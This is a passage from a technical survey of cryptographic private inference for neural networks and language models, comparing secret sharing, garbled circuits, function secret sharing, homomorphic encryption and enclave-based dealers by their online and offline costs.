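With x = 9 and a = 40 modulo 97, they reveal d = 66. The three terms are 88, 42 and 48, which add up to 178, which is 81 modulo 97. Mishra and colleagues report that a quadratic activation takes 192 times less communication and 10,000 times less computation online than a garbled ReLU. Juvekar and colleagues found a similar gap earlier in Gazelle, which computes squares with homomorphic encryption: 2,048 squares took 1.4 milliseconds online, while 1,000 ReLUs took 201 milliseconds.

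The disadvantage of replacing ReLU with a quadratic function is lower accuracy. ReLU leaves a 10 unchanged, but squaring turns it into 100, and four squarings with no rescaling would turn it into 10¹⁶. Deep networks with only quadratic activations are therefore hard to train. Rathee and colleagues reject such replacements because they can reduce accuracy significantly.

Delphi uses a planner, a program that the model owner runs before offering the service. The owner sets a minimum accuracy, and the planner looks for a network that meets it with as many square activations as possible. It trains candidate networks with different layers switched from ReLU to squares, scores each on its accuracy and number of squares, and continues from the better ones. Training is necessary because weights that suit ReLU do not suit squares. The client plays no part in this search, but its answers come from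 a slightly different network than the owner's original.

Later projects tried other ways to use fewer ReLUs. Ghodsi and colleagues mention CryptoNAS, which designs networks for high accuracy per ReLU, and DeepReDuce, which removes ReLUs from existing networks.

### Early results on image networks

CryptoNets, from 2016, ran a whole network under homomorphic encryption and used squaring as every activation function. It took 297.5 seconds to classify a handwritten digit and exchanged 372 megabytes. Gazelle ran the same network in 0.03 seconds and exchanged half a megabyte. These times are for a single image, and CryptoNets could process a batch of thousands in the same 297.5 seconds. Juvekar and colleagues attribute the gain to re-encrypting after each layer, which lets Gazelle use smaller and faster encryption settings.

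MiniONN, a two-party system from 2017, is a closer match to Gazelle because it also used garbled circuits for ReLU. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, MiniONN's online phase took 72 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes of communication, while Gazelle's took 3.56 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes.

Delphi then shortened the online phase again, to 3.8 seconds and 60 megabytes for ResNet-32, compared with 82 seconds and about 560 megabytes for Gazelle, according to Mishra and colleagues. Moving the encrypted products offline explains much of the time saved, but not all of the reduction in communication. Ghodsi and colleagues put the garbled circuits for ResNet-32 at close to 5 gigabytes, or roughly 300,000 ReLUs at 17.2 kilobytes per ReLU. With 2 kilobytes of online communication per ReLU, the total would be about 600 megabytes, so Delphi could reach 60 megabytes only by replacing most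 of the ReLUs with squares. The 6.99 seconds that Rathee and colleagues measured is for a version of the network that kept all its ReLUs.

All of these were small networks for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The results are now mainly of historical interest, although most later systems still have to compute a non-linear function on a value that nobody may see.

### Smaller circuits and cheaper comparisons

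Ghodsi and colleagues kept the garbled circuit but moved most of the computation out of it. ReLU(x) is x multiplied by 1 if x is positive and by 0 if x is negative, so the circuit only has to compute the sign of x. The parties then do the multiplication using a Beaver triple.

They also dropped the modular addition and had the circuit compare the server's share with the modulus minus the client's share. In the example, 55 is larger than 97 − 59 = 38, so the value is positive. This shortcut gives the wrong sign when the masked value wraps around the modulus. The probability of this is |x|/p, which is 17/97 here but tiny for the large primes in real systems. Leaving out the lowest bits of both numbers makes the circuit even smaller but sometimes turns small positive values into 0. The networks kept their accuracy even when more than 10% of their ReLUs gave wrong results, and they ran up to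 three times faster than under Delphi.

CrypTFlow2 computes every ReLU exactly without a garbled circuit. It can use shares modulo a power of two, where the top bit of a number is its sign. For example, with 8-bit numbers, the parties can share the secret 5 as 200 and 61, because their sum, 261, is 5 modulo 256. The secret's top bit depends on the top bits of the two shares and on whether adding their lower seven bits produces a carry. Each party knows the top bit of its own share, so only the carry is difficult to compute.

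The lower bits are 72 and 61. They produce a carry if their sum is at least 128, that is, if 72 is larger than 127 − 61 = 66. One party knows 72 and the other knows 66, and they have to find out which is larger without showing each other the numbers. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know who is richer.

The parties split each number into four-bit pieces, so 66 becomes (4, 2) and 72 becomes (4, 8). The leading pieces are equal, so the comparison depends on the last ones, and 2 is smaller than 8. To compare two pieces in secret, one party writes down 16 answers, one for each value the other party's piece could have, and flips all or none of them depending on a random bit. The other party fetches the answer for its own piece by oblivious transfer. The two parties then hold shares of the answer, and they combine the results for all the pieces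 using Beaver triples for single bits. The secret is negative if there is an odd number of ones among the carry bit and the top bits of the two shares. In the example, these bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the secret is positive.

For 32-bit numbers, a ReLU computed this way takes 3,298 bits of communication, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit. It takes seven rounds of messages instead of two, which adds delay over long distances, but all the ReLUs in a layer can share the same rounds. For ResNet-50, a much larger image network, Rathee and colleagues reduced the time for the ReLU layers from 137 seconds to 16 on a local network, and from 1,285 seconds to 69 between western Europe and the eastern United States. In the ResNet-32 comparison with Delphi, the time fell from 6.99 seconds to 0.63.

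According to *SecONNds* (2025), Cheetah, a two-party system from 2022, uses the same comparison with the same four-bit pieces. *SecONNds* still describes this method as the state of the art for comparisons by oblivious transfer.

### Lookup tables and function secret sharing

An activation function has one input and one output, so two parties could also look up the result in a table. In Tabula, they prepare a table of the function's values, shifted by a secret number s, and each party holds one random-looking share of every entry. During inference, they reveal x + s, where x is the function's input, and each party reads the entry at that position in its table. These two entries are shares of the result. Neither party knows s, so x + s hides x. Lam and colleagues report that this takes 35 to 70 times less communication than garbled circuits at the same precision.

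The table doubles in size with every extra bit of input, so Tabula rounds the activations to fewer than 11 bits, which reduces accuracy by less than 1% to 3%. Each table, like a mask, can be used only once.

Function secret sharing (FSS) avoids these huge tables by splitting a function into two short keys. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sigma*, use it for language models. A trusted dealer picks two masks for each activation, r for the input and r′ for the output, and makes keys for the function

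g(z) = ReLU(z − r) + r′.

Suppose the secret input is 17, the input mask r is 30 and the output mask r′ is 12, all modulo 97. Both parties hold the masked input, 47. Each evaluates its own key on 47, which gives random-looking shares such as 90 and 36. They exchange the shares and add them to get 126, which is 29 modulo 97 and equals ReLU(17) + 12. Both parties now hold the next masked value, and neither has learned 17 or either mask.

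This mask works for a non-linear function, unlike the masks in Slalom and Delphi, because the keys remove it before the ReLU. The dealer knows the mask and so can build this removal into the keys.

The sign test in SIGMA builds on the carry calculation from CrypTFlow2. But in an FSS protocol, both parties know one of the two numbers being compared, the masked value. The other depends only on the mask, so the dealer can hide it in the keys. The test then needs no messages until the parties exchange their shares of the result. SIGMA's test evaluates one key once, and Gupta and colleagues report that it needs less than a quarter of the online computation of earlier FSS protocols. Orca, which uses FSS for image networks, had already shown that GPUs can do this kind of computation quickly. The keys are large, and the dealer has to produce new ones for every inference.

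### Polynomials and bootstrapping in CKKS

In systems that use only fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server has no second party to help it compare values during the computation. It can add and multiply ciphertexts but cannot decrypt them, so it must approximate each activation function with a polynomial. The simplest example was CryptoNets, which used the square function. Newer systems use the CKKS scheme and higher-degree polynomials that closely approximate GELU or the exponential function.

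These polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range. Their error grows quickly outside it, so the designers have to know in advance how large the values in the network can become. Smooth functions such as GELU are comparatively easy to approximate. ReLU has a kink at zero and a sign test has a jump there, so approximating either one closely near zero requires a high-degree polynomial.

A ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications. Computing x¹⁶ takes four, because the server squares x, then squares the result three more times. When the limit is near, the server must bootstrap, which means running the decryption procedure under encryption to get a fresh ciphertext of the same number. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation. Gazelle avoids it by involving the client after every layer, whereas a CKKS client can send its encrypted prompt, disconnect and collect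 the encrypted answer later.

### Softmax, GELU and LayerNorm

Image networks mostly need ReLU, but transformers use functions that are much harder to compute on hidden values. BERT-base, a small 12-layer language model from 2018, computes about 4.7 million GELUs and 2.4 million softmax exponentials for a 128-token input. Under encryption, most of these each need several comparisons, table lookups or successive multiplications.

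SIGMA computes GELU by subtracting a small correction from ReLU. The correction is always the same for x and −x (about 0.159 at both 1 and −1, for example) and is negligible for inputs below −4 or above 4. The protocol therefore needs a ReLU, a test of whether the input lies between −4 and 4, and a table with only 256 entries. A direct lookup for the 50-bit numbers in these models would need 2⁵⁰ entries. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a million GELUs took about 70 milliseconds on GPUs, of which moving keys into GPU memory took 34, communication 20 and computation 16.

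Softmax takes more steps. For each row of attention scores, the parties find the largest score, subtract it from all the scores, compute an exponential for each, add up the results and divide each by the sum. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons in 14 rounds. After the subtraction, every exponential has the form e⁻ˣ with x at least 0, and e⁻ˣ rounds to zero at SIGMA's precision once x reaches 16. That leaves 65,536 possible inputs, which would require a large table, so the protocol splits x into a coarse and a fine part. For example, e⁻³·⁷ is e⁻³·⁶⁸⁷⁵ times e⁻⁰·⁰¹²⁵. Two tables with 256 entries each and one multiplication replace the large table, reducing the online computation by a factor of 100. For the division, the parties look up 1 divided by the sum in another table.

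LayerNorm subtracts the average from a vector and divides by its standard deviation, so it needs an inverse square root. BERT-base computes only about 3,000 of these for 128 tokens, so GELU takes more work than LayerNorm in protocols based on secure multiparty computation (MPC). Under homomorphic encryption, LayerNorm is harder than GELU. Das and colleagues find that a fairly simple polynomial can replace GELU, while the inverse square root takes the longest chain of successive multiplications.

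Softmax and LayerNorm also sum the entries of a vector. If CKKS stores these entries in different slots of one ciphertext, the server has to shift them to align them before adding, as in Gazelle's matrix products. *MOAI* (2026) evaluates both functions without any shifts. On the same type of GPU, its softmax was at least 4 times as fast as that of NEXUS, an earlier CKKS system, and its LayerNorm was at least 87 times as fast. Compared with THOR, another earlier CKKS system, the factors were 22 and 151.

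Many systems also replace the functions with simpler ones, as Delphi did with squares. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems that run language models from start to finish. Only about 20% of the implementations kept the whole prompt encrypted and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts. A speed record for a simplified model is therefore weak evidence of how fast the model users want would run. The survey also found that, with good polynomial approximations, accuracy stayed high in unmodified models from BERT-Tiny up to Llama-3-8B.

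### Multiplying two secret matrices in attention

Attention computes its scores as QKᵀ, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by V. All three matrices are computed from the tokens' vectors, so none is fixed in advance, and Delphi's method for linear layers does not apply.

MPC systems multiply matrices using Beaver triples made of whole matrices instead of single numbers. To multiply the secret matrices X and Y, the parties reveal only X − A and Y − B, where A and B are random matrices. Multiplying a 128 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 128 matrix takes about a million multiplications, but the parties reveal only 16,384 numbers. With a separate triple for each multiplication, they would have to reveal about two million. In SIGMA, both parties already hold the masked versions of X and Y from the previous step, so they can skip this exchange, and the dealer supplies shares of the masks and of their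 product.

Hybrid systems can use homomorphic encryption instead. If the client holds one share of each matrix and the server the other, then

XY = X₁Y₁ + X₁Y₂ + X₂Y₁ + X₂Y₂,

where 1 marks the client's shares and 2 the server's. Each party computes the product of its own two shares without help. For the mixed products, the client encrypts its shares and the server multiplies the ciphertexts by its own, which it knows in plaintext. It adds a random mask before returning the result, as in Gazelle. A system that uses only CKKS has to multiply two ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by known weights and brings the next bootstrapping closer.

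In these systems, even a matrix product ends with a non-linear step. SIGMA scales fractions by 2¹², so, as in Slalom, each product must be divided by the scaling factor once. The two parties could each drop the last 12 bits of their own share, but this loses any carry from those bits, and the result is occasionally completely wrong. Rathee and colleagues warn that such errors add up in deep networks. CrypTen, a widely used MPC library, relies on this shortcut, but Gupta and colleagues cite a proof that it does not meet the standard definition of security. Exact division requires a secret comparison of the low bits for every entry of the matrix. Gupta and colleagues' protocol for this division takes up to 30 times less online computation than earlier FSS systems.

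## The cost of the offline phase

Slalom, Delphi and SIGMA respond quickly once an input arrives because they do much of the work beforehand. Each mask, circuit or key serves only one inference, so they must repeat this work for every input. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared three kinds of cryptographic inference on the same hardware. It points out that idle time can hide the delay of the offline phase, but not the energy or money spent on it.

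### Slalom's enclave does the work anyway

In Slalom, the enclave has to compute the correction term Mr for every mask r. This takes exactly as many multiplications as computing Mx, the product it outsources to the GPU. Outsourcing therefore moves the enclave's work on the linear layer to the offline phase without reducing it.

Tramèr and Boneh found that the image network VGG16 ran 10.7 times as fast with Slalom's masks and checks as in an enclave alone, counting only the online phase. If the enclave alone needed 100 seconds to run the network on a set of images, Slalom would need about 9 seconds online. But the linear layers account for about 98.5 of the 100 seconds, and the enclave has to spend roughly that long computing the corrections beforehand. Under constant load, Slalom would therefore take about 108 seconds in total, so using the GPU would give no speedup. Preparing many masks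 at once would save some time, because the enclave would load each weight less often, but it would not reduce the number of multiplications.

Tramèr and Boneh accept this limit. They consider the scheme viable when data arrives irregularly but needs fast processing. A clinic that sends images only during the day, for example, could let the enclave prepare masks at night.

Checking the GPU's work does not have this problem, because the enclave computes vM once and reuses it for many inputs. An operator who wants correct answers but does not need to hide inputs keeps the full speed-up at any load.

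The enclave is also much slower than the GPU. On MobileNet, a smaller image network, Tramèr and Boneh's GPU classified 900 images a second and their enclave classified 16. If one enclave prepares the corrections at about that rate, the GPU will be idle most of the time. A confidential GPU could compute the corrections much faster, but an operator who has one can run the layer on it directly, without masks.

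Maverick's sparse masks are an exception, since they avoid the full matrix product instead of moving it.

### Delphi's half hour of preparation

Delphi must compute the same product under encryption, which takes far longer. Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*, measured Delphi's code with a small embedded processor as the client, whereas earlier studies had used server hardware for both client and server. They ran ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 64-by-64-pixel photographs. For one photograph, the offline phase took 1,809 seconds and the online phase took 243. The server spent 1,080 of the offline seconds on homomorphic products and 25 on garbling circuits, and sending data took the other 704.

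Delphi's code uses Gazelle's algorithm for the encrypted products, so Gazelle would also need about 1,080 seconds for this network, but the user would have to wait during that time.

The client also has to store the garbled circuits until it needs them. Each ReLU takes 18.2 kilobytes, so the circuits for one photograph take up 41 gigabytes, nearly half the storage of an average smartphone at the time. Garimella and colleagues estimate roughly half a terabyte per inference for the larger photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set.

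Delphi's stored material also depends on the weights, so the server has to compute all the encrypted products again if the model owner updates the network. An update makes Slalom's corrections useless too. SIGMA's keys remain usable after an update that leaves the architecture unchanged, because SIGMA treats the weights as one party's secret input and its offline phase doesn't depend on either party's inputs.

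Garimella and colleagues found ways to shorten the preparation. Computing the encrypted products for all layers in parallel cut the homomorphic step from almost 18 minutes to 2.35. They also swapped the roles in the garbled circuits, so that the client garbles them and the server stores and evaluates them. The client then needs 8 gigabytes of storage instead of 41, and the online phase is twice as fast because the more powerful machine evaluates the circuits. However, the client uses 1.8 times as much energy, and the server would need around 40 terabytes to keep one inference ready for each of 1,000 clients. Together with a better division of the wireless bandwidth, these changes made the whole inference 1.8 times faster, a modest gain for a process that had taken 34 minutes.

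### Storage for a 70-billion-parameter model

For a large language model, the corrections take little space but a lot of computation. An example is a transformer with about 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, which represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. In each layer, the feed-forward block, which contains the activation function, has a width of 28,672, and the K and V vectors in attention have 1,024 numbers each.

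Each layer has seven weight matrices:

- Three produce Q, K and V, with 8,192, 1,024 and 1,024 outputs.
- One processes the result of attention and has 8,192 outputs.
- Two expand the vector for the feed-forward block and have 28,672 outputs each.
- One shrinks it again to 8,192 outputs.

A Slalom-style enclave needs one correction value per output. For each token, this is 83,968 values per layer and 6,717,440 across all 80 layers, or 27 megabytes at four bytes per value. VGG16 needs twice as many values for a single photograph because its convolutions produce large outputs from few weights.

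To compute these corrections, the enclave has to multiply once for every weight in the matrices, or about 68 billion times per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the corrections would take up 40 gigabytes and require about 100 trillion multiplications. A fast disk could store and deliver them easily enough, but producing them inside an enclave is harder.

SIGMA's keys are much larger. Das and colleagues list 255 gigabytes per query for a 7-billion-parameter model and 419 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model, and project about 1.4 terabytes for 70 billion parameters. They describe this as the key material needed to generate one token, since each pass through the model yields one new token. But Gupta and colleagues ran these models on 128-token inputs, so each pass also processes 128 tokens, while Slalom's 27 megabytes covers only one token.

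Delphi's method would need a garbled circuit for every activation. The feed-forward blocks compute 28,672 × 80, or about 2.3 million, activations per token, which is close to the number of ReLUs that ResNet-18 computes for a whole photograph. Even if the model used simple ReLUs, the circuits would take up 42 gigabytes per token. With the sequence length made equal, the figures are:

| Stored material for the 70-billion-parameter model | Per token | For 128 tokens |
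|---|---|---|
| Slalom-style corrections for the weight matrices | 27 MB | 3.4 GB |
| Delphi-style garbled circuits, if every activation is a ReLU | 42 GB | 5.3 TB |
| SIGMA's keys for the whole model (projected) | 11 GB | 1.4 TB |

SIGMA's keys are about 400 times as large as the Slalom-style corrections, but they also cover the activation functions, softmax, attention and the rounding after each product, and they keep the weights secret from the other party. Slalom needs no stored material for the non-linear steps, which its enclave computes directly, and it reveals the weights to its GPU. Most of the space in SIGMA's keys therefore goes to steps that an enclave can do itself, and very little goes to the masks for the linear layers, which both families use.

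This also helps explain why SIGMA's keys grow more slowly than the models. When the parameter count rises by 86%, from 7 to 13 billion, the number of activations grows by 57% and the keys by 64%. Longer prompts are a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues note that storage for such keys grows at least in proportion to input length, so a 1,024-token prompt would need at least 11 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

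### When the stored material runs out

A service with a reserve of masks or keys can answer at online speed until the reserve is empty, after which each query has to wait for new material. Huang and colleagues measured this for Orca, the FSS system for image networks, by running the small network ResNet-20 over a wide-area link that carries 70 megabytes a second. Orca processed about 6 images a second with keys in stock and 0.4 after they ran out.

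The size of the keys explains most of this drop. Huang and colleagues report about 3.8 terabytes of keys for 200 batches of 128 images, or nearly 150 megabytes per image, for a network with only 270,000 weights. The link needs about two seconds to deliver the keys for one image, so the rate cannot exceed one image every two seconds, however fast the processors are. In their simulation of these 200 batches, jobs waited more than 300 seconds when the key store was too small.

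Delphi's reserve runs out at much lower rates. Garimella and colleagues simulated a client with 128 gigabytes of free space, enough for three photographs. At one request every two hours, the offline phase began to add to the average delay. At one every 70 minutes, requests started to queue, and at one every half hour, each had to wait for the full offline phase as well as for the requests ahead of it. *CryptoNite* (2021) had already found that clients run out of storage even at very low request rates, which makes their inferences about ten times slower.

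A system that uses only CKKS prepares nothing in advance for individual inferences, so it never runs out of precomputed material. It does all its work while the user waits, so its speed is easier to predict.

Counting the offline phase can also change which system is faster. For BERT-Base on the slow link, Huang and colleagues report that SIGMA took 47 seconds online but 301 in total. A version of CrypTen, which relies on secret sharing and prepares much less in advance, took 232 seconds online and 243 in total. On a fast local network, Gupta and colleagues had found that SIGMA took less time with its offline phase included than CrypTen took for its online phase alone. But the optimised CrypTen that Huang and colleagues used was more than twice as fast, and on a similar local network it also beat SIGMA's total time. SIGMA is therefore reliably faster only where the operator can prepare and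 deliver the keys during quiet periods.

Delivery takes even longer for large models. Das and colleagues calculate that the 1.4 terabytes of keys for one 128-token query would take about 20 minutes to send over SIGMA's 9.4-gigabit local network, compared with a projected 115 seconds for the online phase. Sending those keys would cost about $28 at the price Huang and colleagues use for data transfer over Amazon's fast links, two cents per gigabyte.

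Keys that don't fit in memory can slow a system down even after they have arrived. In Huang and colleagues' estimate for BERT-Base, reading them from a disk at 1 gigabyte a second reduced throughput to 12% of the online figure. Reading from several fast drives at once, at about 10 gigabytes a second, removed nearly all of this delay.

### Who prepares the random values

According to Gupta and colleagues, the material that two parties need can come from a trusted dealer (as in SIGMA), a general-purpose two-party protocol, or one designed for the task.

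Delphi's client and server create the corrections themselves so that they don't have to trust a third party, and this takes 1,080 seconds of homomorphic encryption. A trusted dealer that knew both the mask and the weights could compute the same values with ordinary multiplications.

Newer methods reduce the communication between the two parties. In what *Correlated Pseudorandomness from the Hardness of Quasi-Abelian Decoding* (2023) calls silent preprocessing, the parties create a pair of short, related seeds. Each then expands its seed into a long string of random values without sending any more messages, and the two strings have the relationship that the online protocol needs. They might be shares of Beaver triples, or the random messages and choices for many oblivious transfers. This saves bandwidth and storage, but the parties still have to compute the expansion, and security depends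 on the assumption that certain error-correcting codes are hard to decode.

The simplest dealer is a third organisation. *VirtualIdentity* (2018), a paper on private user profiling, describes a "trusted initializer" that gives both parties their random values during setup and takes no further part. The initializer never receives the prompt or the weights, and it can supply the values long before either exists.

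However, the dealer knows every mask, and either party could use a mask to recover the secret value behind it, so neither the client nor the server can be the dealer. The dealer must not collude with either party. The dealer must also delete the masks or guard them permanently, because a party that recorded the masked values could use leaked masks to recover the secrets years later.

In a busy service, the dealer also cannot really withdraw after setup. Huang and colleagues' jobs stalled waiting for the dealer to send more keys. In practice, the third organisation would have to run a large service of its own.

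### An enclave as dealer

A TEE can replace the dealer. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), each of two servers has a TEE. The two TEEs first agree on a secret seed, from which both generate the same sequence of random values. Each TEE uses these values to generate the same pair of FSS keys, then gives its server only the key meant for that server. The servers therefore get matching keys without any keys being sent over the network. This avoids the long transfers that slowed Orca and SIGMA, but each TEE has to generate keys as fast as its server uses them.

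*Silentflow* (2025), a system for devices with limited resources, gives the trusted hardware even less to do. It produces the random material for oblivious transfer, in which the sender holds a secret string Δ and a random string v, and the receiver holds a random bit u and the string

w = v ⊕ uΔ,

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The two possible messages are v and v ⊕ Δ, and u is the receiver's choice. Both parties contribute to a common seed inside their TEEs, so the receiver's TEE can compute w without any messages from the sender. The TEEs create only the seeds and a small initial set of such values, and most of the expansion takes place outside them, on the ordinary processor.

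In both designs, the enclave handles only random numbers, and the prompt and the weights stay outside it. Its program can be short, which leaves less code to inspect. The program also does the same thing whatever the user types, so an attacker who observes its timing or memory access learns nothing directly about the prompt.

But the secrecy of the prompt depends on hardware again. If a server extracts the common seed from its own TEE, it can recompute every mask and remove the masks from the values it has received, including those it logged earlier. The parties also need attestation, because a server that passed off an ordinary program as its TEE would help choose the seed and so learn it. A protocol with such a dealer therefore relies on the chip's manufacturer much as Slalom does, even though the protocol's online phase uses only cryptography.

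*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* reduces this dependence by spreading the dealer's work over several different kinds of TEE at each server. Each TEE generates a random share of the mask, so an attacker who breaks all but one of them learns nothing about the mask. The TEEs must generate the FSS keys jointly, without any one of them having the whole mask, which takes more work than generating the keys in a single TEE.

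## How fast purely cryptographic inference is on transformers

Once the masks, triples or keys are in place, the user still has to wait for the online phase, and with a language model that wait recurs for every token of the answer. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which yields the first new token, and then runs again for each further token. In plaintext inference, it stores the K and V vectors of earlier tokens in a key-value cache (KV cache), so each later pass processes only one token.

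Most researchers test their systems on BERT models, which do not generate text. One pass through BERT gives a complete result, such as a classification. A system that takes two minutes for BERT-Base may be fast enough to sort documents, but a chatbot would need hundreds of passes through a much larger model.

### Four designs and their terms

Das and colleagues use the term "evaluation contract" for the conditions under which a published inference time was measured: what the system hides, whom the user must trust, which model it runs, and what the time includes. Four well-known systems have run models with 7 billion parameters or more, each under a different contract.

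BumbleBee needs only a client and a server, so neither has to trust a third party. It computes matrix products with homomorphic encryption and non-linear functions with MPC, as Gazelle does. The published time covers the whole computation and was measured on ordinary processors.

PUMA splits the work among three servers. To share the number 7 modulo 101, the client could choose the pieces 58, 20 and 30, which add up to 108. Each server receives two of the three pieces. A single server learns nothing about the secret, but any two could recover it, so the user has to trust that no two collude. The product of two shared secrets is a sum of nine products of pieces, and for each of these some server holds both factors, so the servers can multiply without Beaver triples or a dealer.

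SIGMA uses two parties and a dealer, whose function secret sharing keys replace most of the online communication. Its published inference time excludes the time needed to generate and deliver those keys.

NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption, so the server computes alone. Its best published time is an average over 32 queries that share the same ciphertexts. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) points out that such batching requires either one user with many simultaneous queries or several users who share a cryptographic key.

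Das and colleagues list these times per token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| System | Who computes | What the time covers | Time per token | Data sent per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties with GPUs, plus a dealer | Online phase only | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
| PUMA | Three servers on a fast local network | Whole computation for the second token | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | Client and server, on CPUs | Whole computation | 832 s | 5.6 GB |
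| NEXUS, 32 queries | Server alone, with four A100 GPUs | One query's share of the batch | 52 s | Not listed |
| NEXUS, one query | Server alone, with four A100 GPUs | Whole computation, derived from the batch | About 28 min | Not listed |

Neither SIGMA nor PUMA is clearly faster. SIGMA appears seven times as fast on a 7-billion-parameter model, but that excludes delivering its 255 gigabytes of keys, which would take another 217 seconds over a 9.4-gigabit network. With delivery included, SIGMA needs about four minutes and PUMA less than three. However, SIGMA's pass processes 128 tokens, while PUMA's 164 seconds covers one token after the prompt is finished.

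### Newer systems

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improved the two-party hybrid design. The client holds the CKKS decryption key, and the server computes the matrix products on ciphertexts using an A100, a data-centre GPU. Before each non-linear step, the two parties turn the encrypted result into additive shares, as in Gazelle, and afterwards turn the shares back into a ciphertext.

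These conversions take time because ciphertexts are large. CKKS works with complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and earlier hybrids left the imaginary part empty during conversion. EncFormer puts a second vector there. This cuts the traffic for converting two vectors from 21 megabytes to 10.5, and trimming parts of the ciphertext that the server no longer needs reduces it to 6.4. EncFormer also arranges the numbers in each ciphertext so that one matrix product can use the output of another without reshuffling it.

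For BERT-Base with 128 tokens, Zhu and colleagues give the following times in minutes. BOLT and BLB are two earlier hybrids.

| Bandwidth and round-trip time | BOLT | BumbleBee | BLB | EncFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 15.5 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 18.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 77.9 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | 122.7 | 21.3 | 13.2 | 8.9 |

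The figures for the other three systems come from their own papers, so differences in hardware and software may explain part of EncFormer's lead. EncFormer's best time is still about 28,000 times the 4.5 milliseconds that the same GPU takes for plaintext inference. EncFormer also replaces the standard non-linear functions with simpler ones and needs extra training for each task.

In a second experiment, the same team rebuilt EncFormer on the encryption library that two FHE systems use, which makes the results more informative about the choice between hybrids and pure FHE. BERT-Base then took 180 seconds on the local network and 218 on the slowest network. Powerformer, an FHE system with simplified non-linear functions, took 344 seconds, including 104 for bootstrapping. THOR, which approximates the original functions, took 623 seconds, including 338 for bootstrapping. EncFormer, like Gazelle,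 avoids bootstrapping by keeping the client involved.

FHE alone can now run Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) process a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers in 366 seconds on a single H100 GPU, using 59 gigabytes of its memory. This time excludes turning the prompt into vectors and encrypting them, which the client does. Their system, Themis, hides the prompt but does not guarantee protection for the weights, which the server holds in plaintext.

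Themis started from a version of Llama that arranged numbers in ciphertexts the way THOR does. That version took 1,652 seconds. In one layer, multiplying by the weight matrices took 41 seconds, 30 of which went to converting the weights into a form that CKKS can multiply with ciphertexts. The server repeatedly converted the same weights for different ciphertexts. Themis arranges the data so that it can reuse each converted weight up to 16 times, which cut the conversion time from 30 seconds to 1.

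To check quality, Fan and colleagues replaced the non-linear functions with their polynomial approximations and ran the model in plaintext. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79 on a small sample of eight 128-token passages. They did not report perplexity for the encrypted model, but it produced the expected next token in all three repetitions of one test.

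For comparison, they cite an encrypted Llama-2-7B by Park and colleagues that takes 85 seconds on eight consumer GPUs. Its input is 4,096 tokens long, but only the last 128 are encrypted. This could suit a private question about a public document, but not one about a confidential contract.

### Generating text and reading long documents

Themis takes 366 seconds to produce its first token. If it had to repeat the full pass for every token, a 500-token answer would take more than two days. A KV cache would help, but the methods of packing numbers into ciphertexts that suit prefill are a poor fit for generation. With a cache, each pass multiplies a matrix by a single vector instead of by the vectors of a whole prompt. A 4,096-number vector would fill only an eighth of the 32,768 slots in a typical ciphertext, and the server does the same work whether or not the slots are full.

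*Cachemir* (2026) addresses this by packing repeated copies of the vector into a ciphertext, so that each operation does useful work in more slots. It also plans bootstrapping around the cache. *ROSETTA* (2026) instead generates tokens by combining CKKS with TFHE, an encryption scheme better suited to comparisons and table lookups.

Lim and colleagues still regard fully private text generation under homomorphic encryption as an open problem. To continue without the client, the server must choose the next token from encrypted scores, then convert that encrypted token into the vector for the next pass. Existing systems leave the conversion to the client. Methods exist for choosing the token, but nobody has yet combined them with encrypted conversion and an encrypted cache in one system. If the client instead decrypts each token and sends back a new vector, it must stay online for the whole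 answer.

Long inputs are a separate problem because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the number of comparisons. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running Mamba-2, a different kind of network that processes text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A 12-layer model takes 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text, on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. That is slow, and the approach doesn't help someone who wants to use an existing transformer.

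### The same model on the same machines

Huang and colleagues removed many of these differences by running three designs on identical machines, each with one A6000 GPU. They used an optimised version of CrypTen for MPC based on secret sharing, SIGMA for function secret sharing, and NEXUS for FHE. The model was BERT-Base with a single 128-token input. The times in seconds are:

| Round-trip time and bandwidth | CrypTen, online | CrypTen, total | SIGMA, online | SIGMA, total | NEXUS (estimated) |
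|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms, 50 GB/s | 5.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 149 |
| 0.02 ms, 1 GB/s | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 182 | 183 | 33 | 38 | 149 |
| 70 ms, 1 GB/s | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
| 70 ms, 70 MB/s | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |

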